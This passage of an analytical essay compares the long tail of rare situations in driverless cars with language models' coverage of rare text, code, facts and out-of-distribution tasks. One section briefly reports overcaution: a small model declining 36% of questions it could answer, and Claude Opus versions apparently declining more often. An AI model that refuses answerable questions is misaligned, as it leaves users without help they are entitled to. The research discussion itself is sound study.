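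The figures are also weak evidence of how well the cars handle rare events. The 11 freeway entries in the autumn and the school-bus passings in the 2025 recall caused no collisions, so they don't add to a crash rate. Most human crashes presumably come from ordinary lapses such as inattention, speeding and misjudged turns. Waymo's largest reduction in injury crashes between vehicles was at intersections, where it had 15 against an expected 404. A car could achieve that by handling routine driving without tiring, and still be worse than people at interpreting a roadblock.

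Even so, the crash rates are evidence against the version of the sceptics' case in which unusual situations make the cars unsafe on city streets. If they did, there should have been many more serious crashes by now. Marcus and Brooks were right, though, that such situations would keep causing trouble.

### Remote assistance and operating limits

Waymo has ways to deal with rare events without training its cars on each one. One is remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the car but doesn't steer or brake it. Even if engineers can't train a car to recognise every strange scene, they may be able to train it to detect that a scene is strange, so that a person can advise it.

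Even then, the person has to answer correctly and in time. In Austin, the car's question was appropriate, but the person answered it incorrectly. A car that fails to recognise a construction zone may never request help. Time is short on a freeway, where a car at 65 mph travels more than 950 feet during a ten-second exchange. On a city street, a car can usually stop and wait, although this may block traffic.

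The Austin case also gives some support to Karpathy's complaint that Waymo had moved the driver out of passengers' sight. If a person's one-word answer can send a car past a school bus, we can't attribute the crash record to the software alone. The car still counts as driverless by Dolgov's test, which is whether it needs a human behind the wheel. The engineering standard that the NTSB cites partly supports him, because under it a car of Waymo's type should handle failures and come to a safe stop without human help.

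Both descriptions can be accurate. A car may drive itself for nearly all of its miles and still depend on people in the rare cases that the long-tail argument is about. To judge how well the software handles those cases without help, we would need to know how often the cars request help per mile, whether that rate is falling, and how often they would have chosen correctly without an answer. A falling crash rate alone isn't enough, because it could come from better software or from more and better human assistants.

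The other method is to narrow the operating limits, as Waymo did after the San Antonio flood and again in November. Operating limits remove some kinds of case, whereas remote assistance makes mistakes less serious. The car is no better at handling floods, but it encounters fewer of them. Limits work best for hazards that a company can predict from a map, a forecast or a schedule of roadworks. They work badly for a roadblock that police set up because debris has just fallen on the road, unless the company stops using the freeway entirely.

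Giving up freeways is expensive. Engadget pointed out that doing so could change Waymo's routes, the length of its rides and how its prices compare with those of Uber and Lyft. If a company had to exclude every setting in which its cars met a new kind of surprise, its service would shrink as the company gained experience, which is the kind of stall the sceptics predicted.

Waymo says it opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston in August 2026, and by November it was carrying passengers in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter. But that month it also lost freeway service in all five areas where it had offered it. To resume freeway service in California, it has to satisfy the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It made a similar fix in June, but new closures exposed gaps in it within about four months.

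## How repetitive text, code and everyday requests are

Waymo's cars kept encountering lane closures that its June repair did not cover. A language model would encounter such gaps less often if writing, code and requests were more repetitive than road conditions. Researchers have measured repetition in all three, but their results range from almost nothing new to almost everything new, depending on the length of the passages they compare and how closely the passages must match.

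### Words and sentences

If Zipf's law held exactly and the most common word occurred *C* times, the words ranked from roughly *C*/2 to *C* would occur only once, and they would make up half the vocabulary. The Brown corpus, a standard sample of American English, comes close to this. It has about 1.16 million words in total, and about half of its 56,000 distinct words occur once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next word of similar text is new is the number of words that occur once divided by the total, which is 28,000 divided by 1.16 million, or 2.4%.

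Vocabulary keeps growing as a corpus gets longer, but ever more slowly. Heaps' law describes the number of distinct words as a power of the length of the text, with an exponent below 1. If the exponent were 0.6, ten times as much text would contain four times as many distinct words, and new words would turn up 40% as often as before. After a trillion words, about one word in 10,000 would still be new. New words would never stop appearing, as we'd expect of a heavy tail, but few would matter much, since many are presumably names and misspellings.

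The number of distinct words in a text depends on its variety as well as its length. *On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle et al., 2012) uses the Brown corpus alongside a Project Gutenberg sample that is more than twice as long but has only 51,000 distinct words. This is probably because the Gutenberg sample consists of whole books, while Brown takes short extracts from many kinds of writing. Similarly, a fleet that drives the same streets every day may log many miles but few new kinds of event.

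A sequence of words is much more likely to be unique than a single word is. Hindle and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict each word from the words just before it and measured the uncertainty in bits. An uncertainty of *b* bits is equivalent to a choice among 2^*b* equally likely words. For English, the uncertainty fell from about 10 bits with no context to just under 8 bits, or about 256 options, with nine words of context.

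This gives a rough idea of when repetition stops:

1. At 8 bits per word, a typical sequence of *k* words has a probability of about 2^(−8*k*).
2. A trillion words is about 2^40, so the sequence should occur about 2^(40−8*k*) times in a corpus of that size.
3. A typical four-word sequence would therefore occur about 256 times, a five-word sequence about once, and a six-word sequence probably never.

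The real lengths are somewhat greater, because a better model would predict text with less uncertainty than these did, and because stock phrases of any length recur. But most 20-word sentences are new even to a model trained on a trillion words. If each new sentence were a new kind of case, language would have a far heavier tail than anyone has claimed for driving, and language models would hardly work.

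### Code

Code is more predictable than English. In some of the ten Java projects that Hindle and colleagues tested, the uncertainty per token (a name, symbol or keyword) fell below 2 bits, which is like choosing among fewer than four equally likely options. Part of the difference comes from punctuation and fixed keywords, and code looks less repetitive without them.

Gabel and Su (2010), in *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, asked how much of a new program a programmer could assemble by copying and pasting alone. Their corpus had 420 million lines of C, C++ and Java from about 6,000 open-source projects. For each project, they calculated the share of tokens that were part of a sequence of a given length also found elsewhere in the corpus. They left out duplicate files and files with identical names so that copies of whole files wouldn't inflate the result.

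The table gives the range across the three languages for the median project.

| Length of sequence | Exact match | Match after renaming variables and functions | Match after renaming, with up to four tokens different |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 tokens (about one line) | 55–70% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 20 tokens (about three lines) | 3–10% | 48–72% | 97–99% |
| 35 tokens (about six lines) | 1–4% | 10–23% | 28–57% |
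| 77 tokens (about 12 lines) | 0.1–2% | 2–5% | 3–7% |

Single lines of code are rarely new, but passages of a dozen lines nearly always are. Gabel and Su thought programmers might already have written every useful statement in C, though probably not every useful function.

The row for 20 tokens matters most for the long-tail argument. In C++, 3% of the median project is familiar if the match has to be exact, but 97% of the same code is familiar if names can change and four tokens can differ. Ignoring names seems reasonable, since a loop does the same thing whatever the programmer calls its counter. Ignoring other differences is riskier, because replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" changes only one token but can introduce a bug.

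Gabel and Su measured what share of one Java game's 20-token sequences also appeared in a set of about 1,000 files, then kept doubling the set until it reached 600,000 files. The share that matched rose quickly at first but had nearly levelled off before they had used half the files. They tested only one project this way, and the unmatched sequences could be a heavy tail or just code peculiar to that game.

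Public archives also contain much less distinct code than their size suggests. In *DéjàVu*, Lopes and colleagues (2017) found that exact copies made up 94% of JavaScript files, 73% of C++ files, 71% of Python files and 40% of Java files on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. The collection held about 430 million files in some 4.5 million projects, according to Lopes's slides, *The Curious Case of Code Duplication in GitHub*, so only about 86 million files, or one in five, were distinct. JavaScript's rate is high partly because programmers often store copies of downloaded libraries with their own code. Those copies add many repeats of popular libraries to a model's training data but no examples of rare ones.

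### What people ask for

Coverage depends on what people ask for, and a corpus shows only what they have written. The largest study of requests is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI and academic economists. They used a language model to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations on personal accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Three topics made up about 77% of use: practical guidance, writing and seeking information. The rest included technical help, images and small talk. Computer programming made up 4.2% of all use.

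OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the same topics led in the second quarter of 2026, though images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that writing made up 38% of Australians' work conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, compared with 40% in OpenAI's worldwide data.

These categories are very broad, so even one with a high share of requests may contain very different ones. About two-thirds of the writing requests in the 2025 study asked ChatGPT to edit, translate, summarise or otherwise rework text the user supplied. "Edit this letter" is one of the most common requests, but each letter is new and may be about anything.

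Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, sorts conversations into finer categories, using a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. Anthropic reported that in November 2025 the ten most common tasks accounted for 24% of use on its Claude.ai website and 32% of traffic from businesses that connect their own software to Claude. By February 2026 the website's share had fallen to 19%, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026).

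Anthropic attributes part of that fall to programmers moving from the website to Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code splits a job into smaller calls, which Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks. One programming job can therefore count as several kinds of work, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean people were asking for more unusual things.

Google's figures on new search queries are the closest published measure of the share of requests that have not been seen before. In 2007, 25% of queries were new to Google, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022). The figure was 15% in 2013, and Google repeated it several times up to February 2022. John Mueller of Google later said that it was still about 15% whenever the company recalculated it, even with AI search, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search*.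 Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025) puts the total at more than 5 trillion searches a year, so 15% would be about 2 billion new queries a day.

Oddly, the figure has stayed at 15%. If people drew their queries from an unchanging source, the share of new ones should fall as Google's records grow. With the exponent of 0.6 used above for words, a tenfold larger record would bring 15% down to 6%. Mueller's explanation was that life keeps changing, which would make many of the new queries out-of-distribution for last year's records. A heavier tail would also slow the decline, and we can't tell from the published figure how much each contributes.

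Google presumably counts queries by their exact wording, so a misspelling can make an old question count as a new query. By that measure, an even larger share of chatbot requests would count as new, since they tend to be longer. Search Engine Journal's *Google Shares First AI Mode Usage Data* reports that people write longer and more conversational queries in Google's AI Mode than in ordinary search.

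### One bug and one row of cones

Three topics cover 77% of ChatGPT use, ten tasks cover 19% of Claude.ai use, and hardly any long request has the same wording as another. The services differ, but most of the gap between these results comes from how broad the categories are. How repetitive driving seems also depends on the categories, as we can see by describing a programming request and a road scene at three levels of detail.

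| Level of detail | Request | Road scene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad | Fix a bug in a program | Drive past roadworks |
| Middle | Fix a function that reads 03/04/2026 as 3 April when the author meant 4 March | Merge left where cones close the right lane of a freeway |
| Exact | Fix that fault in one company's payroll code, where only one office writes the month first and another function has already swapped some of its dates | Merge left at that closure on a wet night, with one cone knocked over and a works truck pulling out through the gap |

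At the broad level, neither case is rare. At the middle level, programmers have discussed ambiguous dates online for decades, and a large fleet that uses freeways would see cones closing a lane fairly often. At the exact level, probably neither case has happened before. Someone could make either domain look heavy-tailed by describing its cases exactly and the other's broadly. People making the long-tail argument risk doing this when they compare a strange street scene with "answering questions".

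As on the imaginary Road B, a kind should cover the cases that one repair fixes. For a competent coding model, renaming the faulty function shouldn't create a new kind. A function that has already swapped some of the dates does belong to a different kind, because a repair that doesn't account for this would swap them back. On the road, a change in the truck's colour shouldn't create a new kind, but a fallen cone does if the software misclassifies the gap as an open lane.

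Which details matter also depends on the system, so finding out whether "ambiguous date" is one kind of case for a coding model requires correcting the model on some ambiguous dates and testing it on others.

### What public corpora leave out

Private code is one large omission. Gabel and Su used only open-source projects, though they doubted that commercial code would give very different results. Commercial code may be about as repetitive, but its patterns may still be unfamiliar to a model trained on public code. In Hindle and colleagues' tests on ten Java projects, a model trained on one project always did worse on the other nine than models trained on those projects themselves. In a separate test on ten types of Linux software, such as mail and graphics programs, the model's uncertainty was usually about one bit higher when it was tested on a different type from the one it was trained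 on, which is like choosing from twice as many options.

Workplaces also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. The payroll clerk in the example may know that one office writes the month first, a rule that may not be in any file. A third gap is anything that has happened since the model's training data ended, such as a change in tax law.

Users can fill some of these gaps by giving a coding model access to material missing from its training data, such as a private codebase or this week's release notes. But the model can't read the clerk's rule until someone writes it down, and the user may not realise that the rule matters.

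OpenAI's usage figures run to September 2026 but leave out business accounts and Codex, its coding agent, so they probably underrepresent business and technical requests, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges. Those requests are the most likely to involve private code and unwritten rules.

### Whether anyone has compared the tails

Nobody seems to have published a like-for-like comparison of the tails of text, code and driving. The measurements above use words, tokens, files, topics, tasks and queries, while road studies use miles, crashes or the random variation in how vehicles move. The exponents in Mobileye's essays don't help, because Mobileye assumed a value for driving.

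A mile of city driving involves many decisions, most of them easy, and one request to a coding agent can involve hundreds, so converting miles into requests would not be enough to compare the two domains. Researchers would have to choose a comparable unit, such as a single decision that could go wrong, and sample it from real use in both.

A fleet operator could then use Gabel and Su's method by cutting new driving into ten-second clips and counting how many match a clip in its archive, first exactly, then ignoring the colours and makes of vehicles, then allowing one other road user to behave differently. The results would show how quickly the share of matching clips rises as the criteria loosen, as the table does for code.

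Even that would compare only how similar the cases look, not how many of them one repair would fix. Until someone measures how many cases a repair fixes in both domains, claims that driving has a heavier tail than text or code, or a similar one, are guesses.

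## How accuracy falls as facts and programming languages get rarer

If the coverage reply is right, a language model should be less accurate on subjects that the web covers less. Counting repeated phrases doesn't test this, because it doesn't measure whether the model gets the rare ones right. Researchers have tested it mainly on facts, because they can count the documents that mention each fact.

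### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how accuracy varies with a fact's rarity in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. A document can mention both without saying where Dante was born, so they checked the documents for 300 questions by hand. A third of these documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

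They then compared these counts with the accuracy of models whose training text was public. The largest, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents.

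Questions about rare facts might be harder for some other reason, so the researchers also trained a smaller model twice. The second time, they left out every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but only slightly worse on those that had few, because the first model had already gotten most of those wrong.

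These results weaken the coverage reply. Kandpal and colleagues discarded any question without a relevant document, so the training data probably covered most of the remaining questions, at least in part. BLOOM still missed three-quarters of the questions that had about ten relevant documents. Even when a fact is on the web, the model has to retain it and produce it when asked.

Accuracy on rare questions improved slowly as models grew. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters, nearly six million times its actual size, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Their introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller, 10¹⁵, as an example of the scale required. Neither figure is much use as a forecast, because both extrapolate far beyond any model they tested.

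Giving models three Wikipedia paragraphs from a keyword search helped more. Accuracy no longer dropped on questions about rare subjects, though the search still worked slightly better for common ones.

Mallen and colleagues independently found the same pattern using popularity on Wikipedia instead of document counts. Razeghi and colleagues (2022) found that performance in arithmetic was linked to how often the numbers appeared in the training data. This is more surprising, because a model that has learned the rule for addition should add rare numbers as accurately as common ones.

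### Obscure facts in 2025 and 2026

Those models are now several generations old. A survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describes four kinds of knowledge that models still tend to lack: less-used languages and dialects, cultures with little presence online, specialised fields, and periods that the training data cover poorly, including both recent events and neglected history. The survey's explanation resembles Liu and Feng's "curse of rarity", but adds that more common material can overwrite a rare fact.

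The closest update of the document-counting study is by Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the answers for accuracy and relevance. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. For 16 models of known size, the score roughly followed

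quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19),

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ is a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The two coefficients imply that a model must be about twice as large to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many works.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model Smith and colleagues tested, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. They estimated that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters, or 30 times as many as the model has. That is much less than the factor of six million from the BLOOM trend, but the two studies used different questions and targets, so the difference isn't a measure of progress.

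The gap between those two topics may also exaggerate the problem. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores had almost no correlation with the number of published works (0.02, compared with a median of 0.55 for all the models). The low score comes from a single topic with ten references. One of the researchers co-founded the service that graded the references, although the others checked it against human reviewers and found 94% agreement.

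Other tests show mostly the same pattern. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 for factual accuracy when writing about well-known subjects, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on obscure ones. The results in *Beyond Questions* (2026) are a partial exception, because GPT-5.4 gave a smaller share of the known facts about obscure subjects than about popular ones, but a slightly larger share of its statements about the obscure subjects was correct (69% against 62%).

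Some facts are still too obscure for any model to recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) sorts 1,400 questions into seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the sixth tier correctly, but the best models answered only 22–28% of the seventh. Many seventh-tier questions ask for a little-known computer scientist's field and one piece of that person's work. Li assigned questions to tiers partly by which models could answer them, so some of the decline results from the design.

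Li's comparison of model sizes depends less on where the tiers begin and end. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to a model's overall score. Among models of the same size, newer ones did hardly any better than older ones, even though small models have improved rapidly at reasoning. We would expect this if reasoning relies on patterns that a network can learn to store more efficiently, while an arbitrary fact takes up space however good the training is.

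### Stored but not recalled

A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave a model the passage leading up to a fact, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply it. They then asked about the fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions (where a band first played, and which band first played there).

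GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall between a quarter and a third of them. Rarity mattered much more for recall than for storage:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Facts from the least-visited fifth of pages | Facts from the most-visited fifth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled directly, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled after reasoning, if stored | about 83% | about 96% |

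The two studies are compatible, because even the subject of a neglected Wikipedia page is probably better known than most of Li's seventh-tier researchers, and Calderon and colleagues caution that their finding may not extend beyond Wikipedia. Models seem to have stored nearly all of Wikipedia but much less of what is outside it.

### Whether models admit ignorance

A gap in a model's knowledge does less harm if the model declines to answer. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested this with 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They told models to answer only if confident and gave them no access to search. They chose the questions for difficulty and did not count how often each answer appears online, so the test measures rarity only indirectly.

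Their firm, Artificial Analysis, has kept testing new models. It publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The shares of wrong answers below are approximate and calculated from the published figures. Version 1.1 of the test, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy.

| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
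| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Original | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Version 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Version 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

GPT-5 was tied for the highest accuracy when Jackson and colleagues published in November 2025. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the same test, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and had halved the share of wrong answers. Models still differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer when they don't have the right one. Artificial Analysis' figures imply that GPT-5.5 did so about 86% of the time. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts the rate at 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

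A cautious model may also decline questions it could have answered. In *Know2Guess* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B declined every question that had no answer, but also 36% of those that had one. Li likewise suspects that later versions of Claude Opus scored lower on obscure facts because they declined more often, not because they had less knowledge.

For the long-tail argument, a model's ability to decline to answer matters almost as much as its knowledge. A model that recognizes it doesn't know something can search or ask the user, as a Waymo car can request remote assistance. If it guesses instead, it resembles the Cruise robotaxi that relied on its estimate of where the bus ended.

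### Rare languages and private libraries

Kandpal and colleagues left open whether the link between frequency and accuracy extends to source code, and none of the newer studies above had models write programs. The findings still suggest where a coding model is likely to struggle.

Writing a program in a little-used language requires knowing both the program's logic and the language's function names and syntax. The logic of sorting a list or handling an empty file is much the same in any language, so a model can carry it over from Python. Function names and quirks of syntax are more like birthdays, because they have to be memorized. A programmer can't work out from general principles whether a library's function is named `parse_date` or `read_date`. If Li's result for facts applies here, models should improve faster at the logic than at recalling rare names.

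AA-Omniscience includes questions about such quirks, for example which type of error one misuse of JavaScript's "delete" operator produces. Artificial Analysis charts results for individual programming languages, but it scales each language separately, from the worst model to the best. The chart therefore helps someone choose a model for a language but can't show whether models do worse in rarer languages.

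Accuracy on whole programs could fall much faster than accuracy on single facts, because one wrong name may stop a program from running. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a program calls five functions from a library. If the model recalls each name correctly 95% of the time, all five will be right in 77% of attempts. If the library is obscure and the model recalls each name correctly only 60% of the time, all five will be right in 8% of attempts.

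When maintainers rename a function in a popular library, a model's training data may contain thousands of uses of the old name and none of the new one. The data then favour the wrong answer, and the library's popularity makes this worse. Badhe and colleagues note that models often give outdated information about things that changed after their training. Private libraries are a different problem because they have no public examples, so collecting more of the web won't help.

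### More data

More training data extends coverage unevenly. Based on the BLOOM trend, five times as many relevant documents would raise accuracy by only about seven percentage points. Adding different sources doesn't necessarily fill the gaps either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large text collections and found that subjects that were obscure in one were usually obscure in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

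Newer models can recall rarer facts. Li and some peers regularly ask new models about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but gave made-up names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones from 2023. The example doesn't show whether better data, a larger model or something else caused the improvement.

Developers of self-driving cars can collect more rare events by driving more miles, but they have no archive like the web to speed this up.

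### Looking up the answer

A model that can search doesn't need a fact to be in its training data, as long as the fact is available somewhere else. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports nearly perfect scores on a set of short factual questions once models can use tools. *Search Arena* (2025) found that Gemini models with search levelled off at about 90% on an earlier version of those questions.

Search is more likely to fail on harder questions. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a system that looks up information to answer questions about pictures. It was right 74% of the time about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get more than 10,000 views a month, and 41% of the time about those with fewer than 100. In 26% of the failures, the subject wasn't in the reference collection at all. In another 12%, the subject was there but the system didn't find it.

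How much search helps may also depend on what a model learned in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) raises the possibility that a model first guesses the answer from memory and then searches mainly to confirm it. If so, search will help least with subjects missing from its training data. For code, the user can often avoid this problem by supplying the library's documentation.

A car can use outside information too, such as a detailed map, a schedule of roadworks, a warning from another car in the fleet or advice from a remote assistant. Like operating limits, these sources help more with planned closures than with sudden hazards, and a car on a freeway may not have time to wait for an answer.

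### Reasoning and running code

Reasoning before answering mostly helps a model use what its training data already covered. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the strongest reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Li found that reasoning helped most on moderately obscure questions and not at all on the most obscure tier.

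Running code is different because it gives the model new information. In the five-function example, the model that recalls each name 60% of the time gets two names wrong on average. If it can list the library's functions, and each error message leads it to correct one name, the program should run after about two more attempts. This works even if the training data never mention the library. It doesn't catch calls to a function that exists and runs without an error but does the wrong thing.

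A car can reason too, but only for as long as the traffic allows. It can gain information by slowing down and taking a second look, as Koopman did when he saw the dog on its hind legs. It can't try a manoeuvre and undo it if it causes a crash. It can simulate the manoeuvre first, but if the simulation wrongly treats a gap between cones as an open lane, the result will be wrong too.

### How much of the tail the web covers

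Patel's remark that language models "get to see everything" is close to true for Wikipedia, although models can't always recall their training data. It is much less accurate for little-known researchers, small languages and recent changes, and wrong for private code. The web covers the tail unevenly, and the parts it covers poorly are mostly the same from one collection to the next.

How often this matters depends on the share of requests about subjects the web barely covers. That share is unknown because usage studies sort requests by topic or task, not by how much training text exists on each subject.

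This evidence counts against the sceptics' strong conclusion that progress will stall. On the same 6,000 difficult questions, the best accuracy rose from 39% to 67% in under a year without search. Generalisation should help least on these questions, so a low score shows the limits of a model's memory but is weak evidence about whether it can apply a familiar rule to an unfamiliar case.

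## How language models do on problems unlike their training data

Marcus argued that neural networks fail because they can't learn general rules. One way to test this is to take a task that language models do well and change a detail that wouldn't matter to anyone who had learned the rule. Several such experiments between 2023 and 2025 seemed to support the sceptics, though they used models that are now well out of date.

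### One cipher with 25 settings

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" The decoding method is the same for all 25 possible shifts, but some shifts are much more common online than others. People on forums hide spoilers with a shift of 13, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and writers explaining the idea often choose 1.

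In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked a June 2023 version of GPT-4 to decode 100 sentences written in a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They told the model the shift and gave it an example. It decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least 50% with a shift of 13. With a shift of 2 it decoded only 2%, and with every other shift it decoded less than 3%. A shift of 2 can't be much harder than a shift of 3, so the obvious explanation is that it is rarer in the training data.

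They found similar gaps in other tasks:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Transform a number | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

The common version of the number task is converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting also provided a check, because alphabetical order is mentioned in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

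GPT-4 was also better at decoding messages that were likely sentences. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable ones with scrambled words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer).

When a model can't decode a cipher reliably, it has several candidate answers and tends to choose the one that is most likely as English. With perfect decoding, only one answer would fit the message, and its likelihood wouldn't matter. GPT-4, for example, decoded the shift-2 version of "Well, if they don't come, so be it" as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." Such errors can be hard to notice because they replace something unusual with something more ordinary.

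McCoy and colleagues claimed only that rare tasks are harder for language models, not that they are impossible. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), they repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering. o1-preview scored 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones. The gap between common and rare tasks reappeared when the tasks were harder, for example when every word to be sorted began with "i". The model's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely.

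Better instructions can also help. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method of generating task instructions that improved decoding most on the less common shifts. The instructions may have helped by telling models what to do when they reached the end of the alphabet. If so, the models failed in some cases because they didn't work out the procedure themselves, though they could follow it when told.

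### Familiar tasks under other rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 tasks. They asked models to add in base 9, where 5 + 6 is written 12, and to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. They also invented a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero, so item 1 of the list "a, b, c" is "a" rather than "b".

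The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2, all from the first half of 2023 or earlier. To check that a model had understood the new rule, it included easier questions, such as which number follows 8 in base 9. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly. The models usually did better than chance under the altered rules but much worse than under the normal ones. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

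Bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, caused less trouble than bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Giving the models up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap with base 10 but didn't close it for bases 9, 11 and 16. This looks like memorisation, but Wu and colleagues also found that models did better under the altered rules on the tasks they handled better under the normal ones. They concluded that reasoning and recitation can coexist in the same model.

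The altered tasks may also be slightly harder in themselves. Base 11, for instance, needs an extra digit, and people might also make more mistakes in it if they had to answer quickly. The altered version of Python is still a realistic test for a coding model, because a private library may follow different conventions from public code.

### School mathematics with new numbers

GSM8K is a popular collection of school mathematics problems. Its questions are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. To investigate this in *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They reported that the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, although the drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

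The result was weaker than it looked. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that accounted for differences in question difficulty. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The new versions of the questions also used larger numbers, and accounting for that removed the significance in half of these cases. For five of the eight models, the effect lost significance under each of the four alternative prompts they tried.

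A statistically insignificant drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model has learned the rule. A score based on 100 original questions is too imprecise to reveal a small drop, because at 80% accuracy the standard error on 100 independent questions is four percentage points. But the results no longer support the claim that changing the numbers in a question exposes a lack of reasoning in language models generally.

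Another experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues had a much larger effect, and Długosz and colleagues didn't retest it. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because small kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

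Irrelevant remarks like this one reduced accuracy by up to 65%, and even o1-preview's accuracy fell significantly. Some models did no better after seeing eight solved versions of the same question without the remark. School problems rarely include information that the solver should ignore, so a model can learn to use every number it sees. Requests at work often include such information, so this failure is more worrying than mistakes in base 9.

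### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The most publicised of these experiments came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and gradually made the puzzles larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution.

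The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but its accuracy collapsed at around eight discs, which take 255. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to reason less, even though they were well below their output limits.

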